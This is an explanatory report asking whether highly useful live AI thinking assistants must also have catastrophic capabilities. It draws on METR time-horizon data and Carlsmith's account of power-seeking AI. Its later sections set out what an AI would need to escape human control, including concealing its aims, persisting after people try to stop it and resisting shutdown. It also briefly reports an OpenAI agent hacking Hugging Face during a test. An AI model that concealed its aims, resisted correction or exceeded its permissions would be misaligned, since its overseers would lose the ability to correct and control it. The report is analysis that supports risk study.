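# Whether powerful AI thinking assistants require dangerous capabilities

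## The question, its origin and the terms it needs

A live thinking assistant is an AI system that works alongside a person during intellectual work, responds within seconds or minutes, and leaves the decisions to the person. Suppose a scientist uses one while drafting a proposal for a test to detect AI systems that conceal their aims. When she writes that the test would catch any such system, the assistant notes in the margin that this holds only if the system cannot tell a test from ordinary use, and that a paper she cited two pages earlier suggests some systems can. She asks for the best objections a hostile referee could make, and the assistant offers two. She finds one silly and deletes it. The other takes her half an hour to work through and leads her to redesign the experiment. During that time, the assistant has sent no messages and run no code, and she has made the design decisions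 herself.

Ordinary chatbots already do parts of this. Some researchers want a far better version, hoping it would help humanity handle the risks of AI itself, since much of the work on those risks requires the same kind of hard thinking the scientist does. The plan fails if any system good enough to help her in this way is also capable of causing a catastrophe. So the question is whether powerful thinking assistants require dangerous capabilities. A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that would make a catastrophe substantially easier to cause, whoever or whatever uses it. This question is narrower than whether advanced AI is dangerous, because someone can think that some AI systems will be extremely dangerous and still think that a very good thinking assistant need not be one of them.

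### How a language model becomes an assistant

An assistant like the scientist's starts from a language model, a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only this way continues text, which is of limited help. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and mathematics and programming tasks whose results a computer can check. They put written instructions in front of each conversation to set the model's role. They also build ordinary software around the model that passes it the user's document, stores notes between sessions, runs searches, and executes commands the model writes.

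The same model can be part of either tool AI or an agent, depending on the software around it. If the software only shows the model's text to a person, the system is tool AI, which informs or advises people and leaves action to them. If the software feeds the outcome of each command back to the model and lets it issue another until it finishes the task, the system is an agent, which pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions itself.

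A system can therefore have a capability without the disposition or permission to use it, though people often confuse the three. A capability is something the system can do, given suitable instructions and tools. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, classified its Astra model in September 2026, it made a claim only about capability, which does not imply that Astra tends to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

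A system's disposition is what it tends to do, and developers try to shape it through training. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, which includes helping users make their own decisions. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully match the latest version of the document, according to CNA's October 2026 article *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

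Permission covers what the operator and the surrounding software allow a system to do, including which files it can open, whether it has internet access and which steps need a person's approval. These limits are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. According to the same CNA article, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

An assistant could therefore be safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, or because it has the capability but some mixture of good disposition and tight permissions keeps it from doing harm. The first kind of safety is much more comfortable, since nobody has to trust that the training worked or that the software has no security flaws. People disagree about whether an assistant can be safe in this way and still be worth having.

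### From Engelbart's clerk to Live Theory

People wanted such assistants long before language models existed. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart first imagined people doing intellectual work at display terminals in 1951, and he gave a celebrated demonstration in 1968. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He had in mind the problems of diplomats, lawyers and executives as much as those of scientists. Like many people who want thinking assistants now, he thought humanity's problems were becoming more urgent and growing in complexity faster than its population or output.

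To illustrate his idea, he described an architect working at a screen about three feet on a side, with a computer as his "clerk". The architect makes every design choice in the story. He enters a building site, and the clerk draws it in perspective. He specifies a six-inch floor slab and concrete walls eight feet high, asks for catalogue information, and moves the whole structure about five feet. When he checks whether the windows will dazzle drivers on the road above, the clerk works out that one will between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The clerk then traces the future occupants' movements through their day and marks where the building will be congested.

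Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person, his tools, his language and his working methods, rather than the computer alone. He doubted that a lack of raw intelligence was what usually held people back. He thought a small change in one part of the system could spread through the rest. For example, a machine that copies passages quickly lets a writer draft in any order, which makes it easier to keep track of a more complicated argument. His research strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first, starting with computer programming, and use the extra effectiveness to achieve the next ones. That strategy looks more worrying when the tools being improved are themselves AI, because some people now fear gains that feed further gains. In 1962 there was little reason to think a better computer assistant might be dangerous, because computers just calculated, stored and displayed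 information.

In 2024 Sahil, a researcher who writes under that single name, began a series of posts called *Live Theory* by complaining that people fail to take AI seriously in two ways. Some ignore the risk that it might end human civilisation. Others, often the best informed, jump straight to an unknowable superintelligence and skip the period before it, when AI of moderate ability is cheap, fast and everywhere. He compared this second group to people who were excited that the telegraph could send messages over long distances but never imagined that children might one day do all their schooling by video call. He was especially interested in how AI would change research methods, including those used in AI safety. He found it suspect that a new safety organisation would assume it had ten years without allowing for AI to transform its research within three to five. He mostly proposed interfaces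 that adapt to each user and situation.

Many readers struggled to engage with these posts. In September 2025 Abram Demski, a safety researcher who had argued with Sahil about them at length, wrote an explainer, *What, if not agency?* (Demski, 2025). It contrasted an AI agent with what he called a co-agent. He compared an agent that shares our values to a robot superhero who fixes everything, and a co-agent to a powered suit that a person climbs into. He meant this to clarify the older contrast between agents and tools.

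Demski also wrote that Sahil's vision makes sense only if the risks from AI acting on its own are mild or come later. The assistants Sahil describes help people put informal ideas, including ideas about what they value, into precise form. An assistant secretly working against its users could introduce slight errors that the users would then build on. Sahil expects the condition to hold because he thinks the kind of agency that leads to self-protection and power-seeking is hard to build and will lag behind other abilities. Demski is sceptical of that reason but thinks the condition could still hold, perhaps because researchers learn to read the inner workings of models well enough or because they get lucky. He leaves open whether the safe period would last months, years or decades.

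Readers raised several separate points of disagreement in the comments under the explainer. One liked the near-term proposals but was unsure how they would fare as AI grows more capable, and admitted that in many places they would rather the AI just did the work. Another expected custom-made software to increase misuse and make harm harder to trace. A third thought the disagreement depended on a prediction about usefulness, that AI will soon be able to turn informal intuitions into formal definitions, and called it "extremely crux-y". The post *AGI isn't just a technology* puts the crux at agency instead. Technologies do what their designers intend, apart from accidents and side effects, and the post argues that it is misleading to think of artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person) in that way.

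### The argument in four premises

Demski's condition concerns AI that acts on its own. The worry about misuse needs no such AI, so a statement of the pessimistic case has to be more general. It can go like this:

1. The most valuable live thinking assistants need a certain set of capabilities, U.
2. There is a set of capabilities, D, that is enough for catastrophe.
3. U contains D, or always arrives with it.
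4. The danger that such assistants add is greater than the benefit they bring.

If all four are true, people should not build the most valuable assistants, however helpful they would be.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, the overlap claim, which combines two ideas. The first, containment, is that the assistant's job itself requires the dangerous abilities, so no method of building the assistant could leave them out. The second, joint arrival, is that the dangerous abilities come with the useful ones because of how developers currently make these systems, so a change of method could prevent it. For example, an assistant for historians has no use for virology, but it will probably know a good deal of it because developers train models on general text.

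*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey written as a textbook chapter, comes closest to a published statement of the overlap claim. Grey and Segerie write that the capabilities behind AI progress "inherently create new categories of risk". Their examples are more cautious. They suggest that a system that writes better code might also write code to copy itself, and that one that understands people's preferences might learn to manipulate them. The pessimist needs a stronger claim than that these dangerous abilities might develop.

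A capability does no harm unless it is used, so "enough" in the second premise means that once a system has D, only the system's disposition, its permissions, its users' intentions and the world's defences could prevent a catastrophe. Because those defences can change, what counts as D can change even when the AI does not. For example, an ability to break into hospital networks matters less after the hospitals have fixed the flaws it relies on.

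### What counts as a catastrophe, and three ways to one

Thresholds for catastrophe vary widely. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The December 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, set the same economic threshold but described the human toll only as "many individuals", and it counted existential risk as one part of catastrophic risk. The thresholds may change again, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. Grey and Segerie set a far higher threshold, reserving "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million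 people, and from which humanity could still recover.

The lower threshold suits the question better. If a thinking assistant could help somebody kill fifty thousand people, that would be a strong reason not to build it, but the higher threshold would exclude that case. In this report, catastrophe means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or worse. Existential catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

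There are three main routes by which thinking assistants might lead to such harm:

- Loss of control: AI systems act against human wishes, and people can no longer correct or stop them.
- Misuse: a person who wants to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, uses AI to do what would otherwise have taken a team of experts.
- Faster AI research: assistants speed up the work of AI developers, and more dangerous systems arrive before anyone is ready to supervise them.

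OpenAI warned in September 2026 that AI which improves itself without sufficient safeguards could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The company added that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today.

Grey and Segerie also describe harms that build up across society, such as mass unemployment or people losing abilities they no longer use. These harms do not depend on any single system being able to do something terrible. There is no obvious set D to compare with U, so the four-premise argument does not cover them. They could still count against thinking assistants in an overall comparison of harms and benefits.

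### What each side has to show

Each route has its own D. An AI that escapes human control has to supply nearly everything itself, including the goal, the plan and the persistence to carry the plan out while people try to stop it. Someone bent on mass harm already has the goal and can do the physical work, and may lack only knowledge and patient help when something goes wrong. With faster research, the user may mean no harm, and D could be little more than the skills of an excellent research assistant. There are therefore three overlap claims, and one could be true while another is false. For example, an assistant with no ability to pursue goals of its own might still be a great help to a poisoner. The forum post *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* makes a related distinction by dividing catastrophic AI threats into intentional, structural, accidental and agentic ones, and it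 confines the problem of an AI whose goals conflict with its operators' to the agentic kind.

The pessimist has to show that all four premises hold on at least one route. Showing that assistants could help terrorists, and separately that the most useful assistants would need to act like agents, does not complete the argument on either route. The optimist has to find a false premise on every route, though it can be a different one each time. A proof that advisers never turn into rebels would not rule out the routes through misuse and faster research.

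An optimist can dispute the argument in several ways. An assistant somewhat short of the most valuable might give most of the benefit with a much smaller U. Defences might make some D insufficient. Developers might be able to build, or might already have built, a system that has U and lacks D, which would settle the overlap claim for that route at that date. An optimist who concedes the overlap can still contest the fourth premise, because the danger that thinking assistants "add" is only the danger that would not have existed without them. Turning models into thinking assistants may add rather little if companies will build models with D for other reasons anyway, but it may add a lot if the demand for assistants is part of why companies build them.

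## What a live thinking assistant has to be able to do

To compare the useful capabilities with the dangerous ones, we first need to know what the assistant's job requires, which depends on how ambitious the job is. Software that rearranges someone's notes needs far less capability than an assistant that advises a head of government.

### Four levels of ambition

The least ambitious assistant is software that reshapes itself to suit one user. Sahil and his collaborators design such software under the name Live Machinery. In late 2024 they drew up a table contrasting "lazy" uses of AI, which add a chatbot or an automatic summary to an otherwise unchanged way of working, with "live" ones. Live uses drop any fixed structure that people needed only because they lacked cheap, fast AI.

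Textbooks are one of their examples. In the lazy version, a student uploads an economics textbook to a chatbot and asks for summaries. In the live version, an economist never writes a finished textbook. She writes down the results and the intuitions behind them, and AI turns these into a separate book for each reader, with examples that suit the reader's background. The student can add requests, such as a book that makes him laugh. Another example is publishing a conversation without its private parts. In the lazy version, someone asks an AI to summarize the conversation and delete anything that seems private. In the live version, a speaker says "privacy here" while talking, and the AI later produces a version for each listener that keeps the meaning and rhythm but leaves out the private details.

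According to Groundless, a website that collects the group's work, about twenty people built eight prototypes of such interfaces at AI Safety Camp in 2025, and three teams then took up projects of their own. Demonstrations by a tool's builders are weak evidence that it helps anyone else. But the AI doesn't need to be very capable at this level. If the software lays out a page badly, the user sees it at once and loses a few seconds.

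Keeping someone's thinking on track is a harder job, but people already do it for each other. In December 2024 Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, urged readers to hire a human thinking assistant or become one. The simplest kind is a "body double", who sits in the room or stays on a call so that the other person keeps working. A more active assistant listens to the person think aloud and asks what they are trying to find out, or whether they have gone off topic. Raemon has since called this the biggest boost to productivity he knows of, though that is his impression rather than a measurement.

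He thinks AI could do the basic job for people who only need an occasional reminder, and that a chatbot that gives passable advice aloud would be hard to build but feasible. For many people, however, he thinks the help depends on having a live human they could disappoint. If he is right, a more capable model still couldn't replace the human for them, because the model's lack of ability isn't the problem.

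In *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues describe Microsoft Research prototypes that fall between coaching and collaboration. While a person drafts a report, the AI might point out that two sources disagree, suggest another reading of the data or ask a probing question. The researchers want to avoid assistants that weaken their users' critical thinking.

A research collaborator proposes explanations, finds the paper that undermines one of them, and points out when an experiment can't answer the question. Some OpenAI researchers already describe working this way with Codex, the company's coding assistant. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers on the first training stage of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited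 it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

The most ambitious kind of assistant is an adviser on high-stakes strategy. It might help a health minister decide in the first week of an epidemic whether to close schools, or help a company's board decide whether to stop training a model that has started to behave strangely. Experts disagree about such questions, and often about how to settle them. The minister can make the decision only once, and even afterwards she may not know whether the other choice would have been better. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, people still make decisions of this kind, such as whether to scale up, pause or deploy the company's systems.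 People who hope that AI will help humanity handle the risks of AI mostly have the collaborator and the adviser in mind.

### The list U

The set U from the pessimist's first premise contains eight items:

1. Fast response. The assistant answers within seconds, or within minutes if the question is hard. The adaptive software, the coach and the collaborator all need this, because a person who waits an hour for an answer has moved on to something else. The adviser can be slower.
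2. Memory of the user's work. The assistant can draw on old drafts, notes, abandoned ideas and earlier conversations. All four levels need it. The developer can supply much of it with ordinary software that stores documents and finds the right one.
3. A model of the user's aims. The assistant works out what the person is trying to achieve, which often differs from what they typed. The adaptive software needs a simple version of this, such as knowing that a user likes short pages. The adviser needs a deep one, because a minister may have aims that conflict and may not have admitted this to herself.
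4. Domain knowledge. The collaborator and the adviser need to know the field about as well as a specialist does. The coach can manage with little, since a good question often requires no expertise.
5. Reliability and calibrated confidence. The assistant is usually right, and when it isn't sure, it says so. This matters most to the collaborator and the adviser, whose users build on the answers.
6. Conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions that have no answer key, as in philosophy or research strategy. The collaborator needs it some of the time and the adviser nearly always. The coach needs a little, to notice that a line of thought is going nowhere.
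7. Use of software. The assistant searches, calculates, runs code and edits documents. The adaptive software and the collaborator depend on it. The adviser could manage without it if somebody else did the calculations.
8. Long unsupervised action. The assistant works for hours or days towards a goal without anyone checking. No level needs this while the user is present. A collaborator becomes more valuable with it, because the user can hand over a week of experiments and go home, but during that week it isn't a live assistant.

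Most of these abilities come in degrees, so an assistant could have enough of one for a given level but too little for the next. The optimist would most like to remove the eighth, since an AI that acts for days without supervision is much closer to being able to escape control.

### An hour with an assistant

Suppose a public-health researcher argues that governments should stockpile reusable masks because factories could not make enough in the first three months of a pandemic. She gives her paragraph to an assistant, which sets it out in a few seconds as four premises and a conclusion (items 1 and 3). One premise is that everybody would need a mask. She had meant hospital staff, and she spots the mistake immediately because it is her own argument.

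Ten minutes later the assistant points out that this argument conflicts with her notes from March, where she estimated that factories could triple their output in eight weeks (item 2). She opens the notes and finds that the estimate was for disposable masks, so the objection fails. Checking it took her two minutes.

She then asks how long reusable masks last in storage. The assistant says ten years is likely. It adds that it is inferring this from the type of rubber and hasn't seen a storage test (items 4 and 5). She looks for a test and finds one that gives a shorter figure. If the assistant had just answered "ten years", she might have written it down, and the error could have survived until a reviewer or warehouse manager noticed.

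Next, the assistant writes and runs a small simulation of infections among hospital staff (items 1 and 7). She tests it by halving the stockpile, and infections fall, which makes no sense. The assistant finds a reversed sign in its code. Her test would not have caught a plausible but wrong infection rate.

They spend the last twenty minutes on the strongest objection (item 6), that a government with a full warehouse might neglect its factories and so be worse off in a long pandemic. The assistant argues that this doesn't defeat her argument but only limits it to the first few months, and she is persuaded. This time she has no notebook or test to consult. If the assistant is wrong, the mistake goes into her paper, and her best hope is that a colleague catches it when reading the draft next week.

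The assistant didn't use item 8 during the hour, since it never worked for more than a few minutes before she looked at the result. However, she was less able to catch a wrong answer as the questions got more important. Frequent checks protect her against errors she can recognise, but they do much less when she has asked the assistant because she can't judge the matter alone.

### What time horizons measure

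An assistant like hers has to do short tasks very reliably, but the best-known measurements of AI ability concern long ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks and 12 models, and found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019.

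METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's human testers are also new to the tasks, as a freelance contractor would be, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

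METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has a time horizon of 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate and about three hours at 80%. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, so the larger figure is only a lower bound. In June 2026 it published further results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called not robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some abilities continue to grow exponentially.

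The horizon estimates for individual models are rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times could move any model's horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

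### Reliability on short tasks

METR's figures can give a rough idea of how a model would do on the five-minute tasks of a live session. On the curve METR fits, the odds of success are (h/t)^k, where h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours, (16/3)^k = 4 and k is about 0.83. The model would then succeed on about 98.7% of five-minute tasks. If errors are independent, it would get through an hour of twelve such tasks without a mistake about 86% of the time.

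The formula also shows how much the optimist's case depends on k. Suppose a good assistant must succeed on 99% of five-minute tasks. If k is 0.83, any model that can do this also has a 50% horizon of about 21 hours. At 99.9%, the horizon is about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. If k were 2, a model with a horizon of only 50 minutes would reach 99%. So the job of a live assistant does not itself require long unsupervised action, but current models may become reliable enough at short tasks only by becoming capable of long ones. In terms of the overlap claim, containment looks false for item 8, but joint arrival could still be true.

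This calculation extends METR's curve well beyond where the data support it. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the simple curve fits short tasks badly. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take thirty, then climbs steadily.

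This is partly bad news for live assistants, because cutting half an hour of work into three-minute pieces doesn't make a model much more likely to get each piece right. Smaller pieces help the user only by letting her see errors sooner. But Fithian's result also means that going from thirty minutes to five hours is much harder than going from three minutes to thirty. A model could therefore be good at everything that comes up in a live session and still be far from able to work alone for an afternoon.

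Models like this have existed. When METR introduced its measure in March 2025, models almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, and succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. But the same general improvement that made them reliable on short tasks has since let newer models do longer ones. According to METR, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

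No published result clearly shows a model gaining reliability on short tasks without gaining ability on long ones, though developers may never have had much reason to aim for that. The best candidate for an exception is Mythos Preview. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, at about 14.5 hours for 50% reliability and one hour for 80%. Mythos Preview roughly tripled the 80% horizon, while the 50% horizon appears to have hardly moved. That would be what the optimist wants, but METR's 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is only a lower bound. If the true figure were about 41 hours, both horizons would have grown in proportion. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, between the two measurements.

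### Benchmarks against ordinary work

Measured performance is lower on real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unlike most work because a computer can score them, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR acknowledges these differences, and in its own later tests agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

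OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* reports how often its coding agents succeed at its researchers' actual tasks. From March to October 2026, the success rate of agents working without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may be due to researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

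Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that these agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, and tasks of about nine minutes at Google, based on similar data. Naam reads four hours off METR's chart for Mythos Preview at the same success rate, slightly above the usual figure of three. He also finds that the task length agents could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend had implied. At an 80% success rate, an agent would get through four 16-minute tasks, about an hour of work, without a failure only about 41% of the time.

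At OpenAI, agents improved a great deal at long tasks, but the length of task they could do dependably stayed in the range of minutes. The optimist needs nearly the opposite. A 35% success rate is fine for someone who can run an agent a hundred times and needs one success, but a person in the middle of a conversation gets one answer and has to decide whether to believe it.

Success rates also differ a lot by type of work. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 72% for answering technical questions, the work closest to live assistance. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A user can still benefit from an assistant whose answers to technical questions fail 28% of the time, but only if she can tell which answers fail.

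A stronger model may be a worse assistant. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This is one heavy user's impression.

### Knowing when it might be wrong

An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that about 80% of the answers it calls 80% likely turn out to be right. Good calibration can make a fallible assistant much more useful. Suppose it answers a hundred questions and gets ten wrong. If it sounds equally sure of every answer, the user has to check all hundred or accept ten errors without knowing where they are. If it marks twenty answers as doubtful, and those include eight of the errors, the user can find them by checking only those twenty. Two errors remain in the other eighty answers, an error rate of 2.5%.

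METR's time horizons don't measure whether an agent admits failure, because an agent that fails and admits it scores the same as one that fails and claims success. But METR's data suggest that failures might be partly predictable. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its success therefore depended more on which task it was given than on chance. In principle, a model or an experienced user could learn to recognise the tasks that always fail. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers would help with the mixed third, but not with the tasks that fail every time.

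The newest evidence on whether models recognise their own failures is indirect and mostly discouraging. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers used the term "AI slop" for output that needs careful review before anyone builds on it. These complaints come from people who know the field well and chose which tasks to delegate. A user with less expertise would notice fewer of the mistakes.

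### Questions without an answer key

Developers have made models much better at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works well when a computer can check the answers quickly. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction or judging a philosophical argument, because developers have no easy, reliable way to check whether the model's answer is right.

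METR's November evaluations included two tasks of this kind, according to Newsroom America. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, said that this did not surprise him and that much more work is needed.

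The test-design result is the more relevant of the two to a research collaborator. Designing a good test requires knowing which question matters and how a clever system might pass without the ability being tested, which is close to what people want from an assistant in safety research. However, METR's staff were judging the models' complete designs. A live assistant can be useful just by offering an occasional objection or suggestion that a person recognises as good, and the OpenAI researchers who credited Codex with insights describe something like that. A model that can't produce a useful test alone might still improve one that a person is designing.

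This helps the collaborator more than the adviser. The researcher in the example could discard a silly objection because she knew about masks and factories. A minister choosing between two conflicting expert opinions may be no better able to judge the assistant's opinion than the experts'.

Researchers disagree about how long the gap will last. Many of the OpenAI researchers in the November report said that agents still lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. One of them thought people were better at this for now but, according to Infobae, had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead for long. If agents overtake them, the collaborator and the adviser would become far more useful, though that improvement might also speed up research on AI itself.

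The order in which abilities have arrived so far doesn't clearly support either side. The hacking abilities that OpenAI reports for Astra arrived while models were still weak at the reasoning an adviser needs most (item 6). At least one dangerous ability can evidently develop without strength in item 6, but that doesn't tell us whether a model could be strong in item 6 without the dangerous ability.

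## What an AI system would need to escape control, and whether that comes with usefulness

The best-known list of what an AI system would need to escape human control is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He worries mainly about AI that seeks power, meaning whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Such an AI would work against the people trying to contain it. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the clean-up.

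### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's first property is advanced capability. An AI has it if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can also qualify.

His second property is agentic planning, which means that the system uses a model of how the world works to make plans and carry them out in pursuit of an objective. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count, because it isn't choosing its words to make the business succeed. However, a system that can only answer questions could count if it picked its answers for the effects they would have.

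The third is strategic awareness, which means the system understands the world well enough to work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off. It also uses that understanding when it plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans very well but lacks strategic awareness because it has no model of the world beyond the board.

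### Persistence, concealment and a motive

A system with these properties might still do what people tell it. To escape, it would also need persistence, which means working through setbacks and continuing to run after people try to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists persistence among the conditions for an AI acting on its own to threaten humanity's existence, along with autonomy, access to outside systems and weak safeguards. The same model could therefore be dangerous in one laboratory and harmless in another.

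To escape control, an AI would need to conceal its aims, because people who noticed them early could retrain it or switch it off while that was still easy. It would also need a motive to resist correction. The usual explanation for such a motive is instrumental convergence, the idea that power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an AI might seek them whatever its goal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders think AI will probably cause human extinction unless governments intervene, gives the example in *The Problem* of an AI with the goal of moving a ball up a hill. People who get in its way are obstacles, just as a wall would be. Switching the AI off or giving it a different goal would also keep the ball from reaching the top. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

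But an AI can have some reason to seek power without having enough reason to try. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares such an AI to an employee who could steal from her company by hacking the payment system. She might consider how much she would gain, how likely she is to succeed, what would happen if she failed, how wrong the theft seems to her, and how satisfied she is with her job. He thinks much of the writing on AI risk leaves out these considerations because it imagines an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI is unlikely to fail and can choose whichever route it minds least, so even a slight preference for power could be enough. A weaker AI would have to weigh the same things as the employee.

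Carlsmith adds that the AI must care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. A model with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to acquire extra computers, even if they would help. David Thorstad also thinks people claim too much for instrumental convergence. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he examines mathematical results cited in its support, including one by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and argues that they do not establish the version the argument needs.

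### Comparing the two lists

The table sets these six requirements against the eight items on the live assistant's list.

| What escape requires | Nearest items on the assistant's list | Does the assistant's job require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Domain knowledge (4), conceptual reasoning (6), use of software (7) | Partly. A collaborator needs research skill and an adviser needs strategy. Neither needs to hack or manipulate people. |
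| Agentic planning | Model of the user's aims (3), long unsupervised action (8) | Only briefly, while working out an answer. |
| Strategic awareness | Model of the user's aims (3), domain knowledge (4) | Mostly yes for the adviser, hardly at all for the adaptive software. |
| Persistence | Memory (2), long unsupervised action (8) | Memory, yes. Carrying on after the user says stop, no. |
| Concealment | Model of the user's aims (3) | No, and it conflicts with calibrated confidence (5). |
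| Motive to resist correction | None | No. The user corrects the assistant all the time. |

Strategic awareness is one of the more worrying shared abilities. An AI that advises a health minister has to know how governments and companies gain and lose influence, and a good one could easily answer questions about how a developer shuts a model down. An assistant whose job needs none of this will probably know it anyway. Carlsmith notes that training on huge amounts of internet text seems a poor way to limit what a model understands about its own situation. In terms of the overlap claim, the adviser's job requires strategic awareness (containment), while simpler assistants probably acquire it along with their useful abilities (joint arrival).

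Concealment is harder to classify. To explain something well, an assistant has to know what the user already believes and is likely to misunderstand, and the same knowledge would help it deceive her. But deceiving her would make the assistant worse at its job if she could find out.

### Whether the job needs planning

In his 2022 report, Carlsmith gives three reasons why developers might end up building planning systems with strategic awareness. Such systems may be more useful. They may be the cheapest way to get useful work with current training methods, even if the work doesn't require planning or strategic awareness. Or these properties might appear as a by-product when developers train a sophisticated system for something else. He compares the second case to a world in which the only cheap way to make tables is from flammable wood, so people buy flammable tables though they'd be just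 as happy with fire-resistant ones.

He puts the most weight on usefulness, and says he would be substantially reassured if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people care about. If he is right about usefulness, that supports the claim that useful systems must have the capabilities needed to escape control, while the tables and by-products support only the claim that the two arrive together.

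He also thinks planning can help a system that only provides information, since it has to decide which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. The public-health researcher's assistant in the previous section, for example, had to decide how to test her argument about masks. But it was only planning how to answer her, and the plan ended when the answer was finished. To escape, it would need a plan for acting in the world that continued after she closed the document.

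Carlsmith warns against assuming that a task needs whatever ability people use for it. The self-driving cars of 2022, for example, managed with little of the broad understanding of what is going on that driving, like writing complex code, might have seemed to require. Several modest systems can also do together what seems to need one planner. He imagines automating a chief executive's strategic work with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, and a third that predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. None of these systems is trying to run the company, but together they do plan, so the combination could still be dangerous, though a person could take over one of the parts and check the rest.

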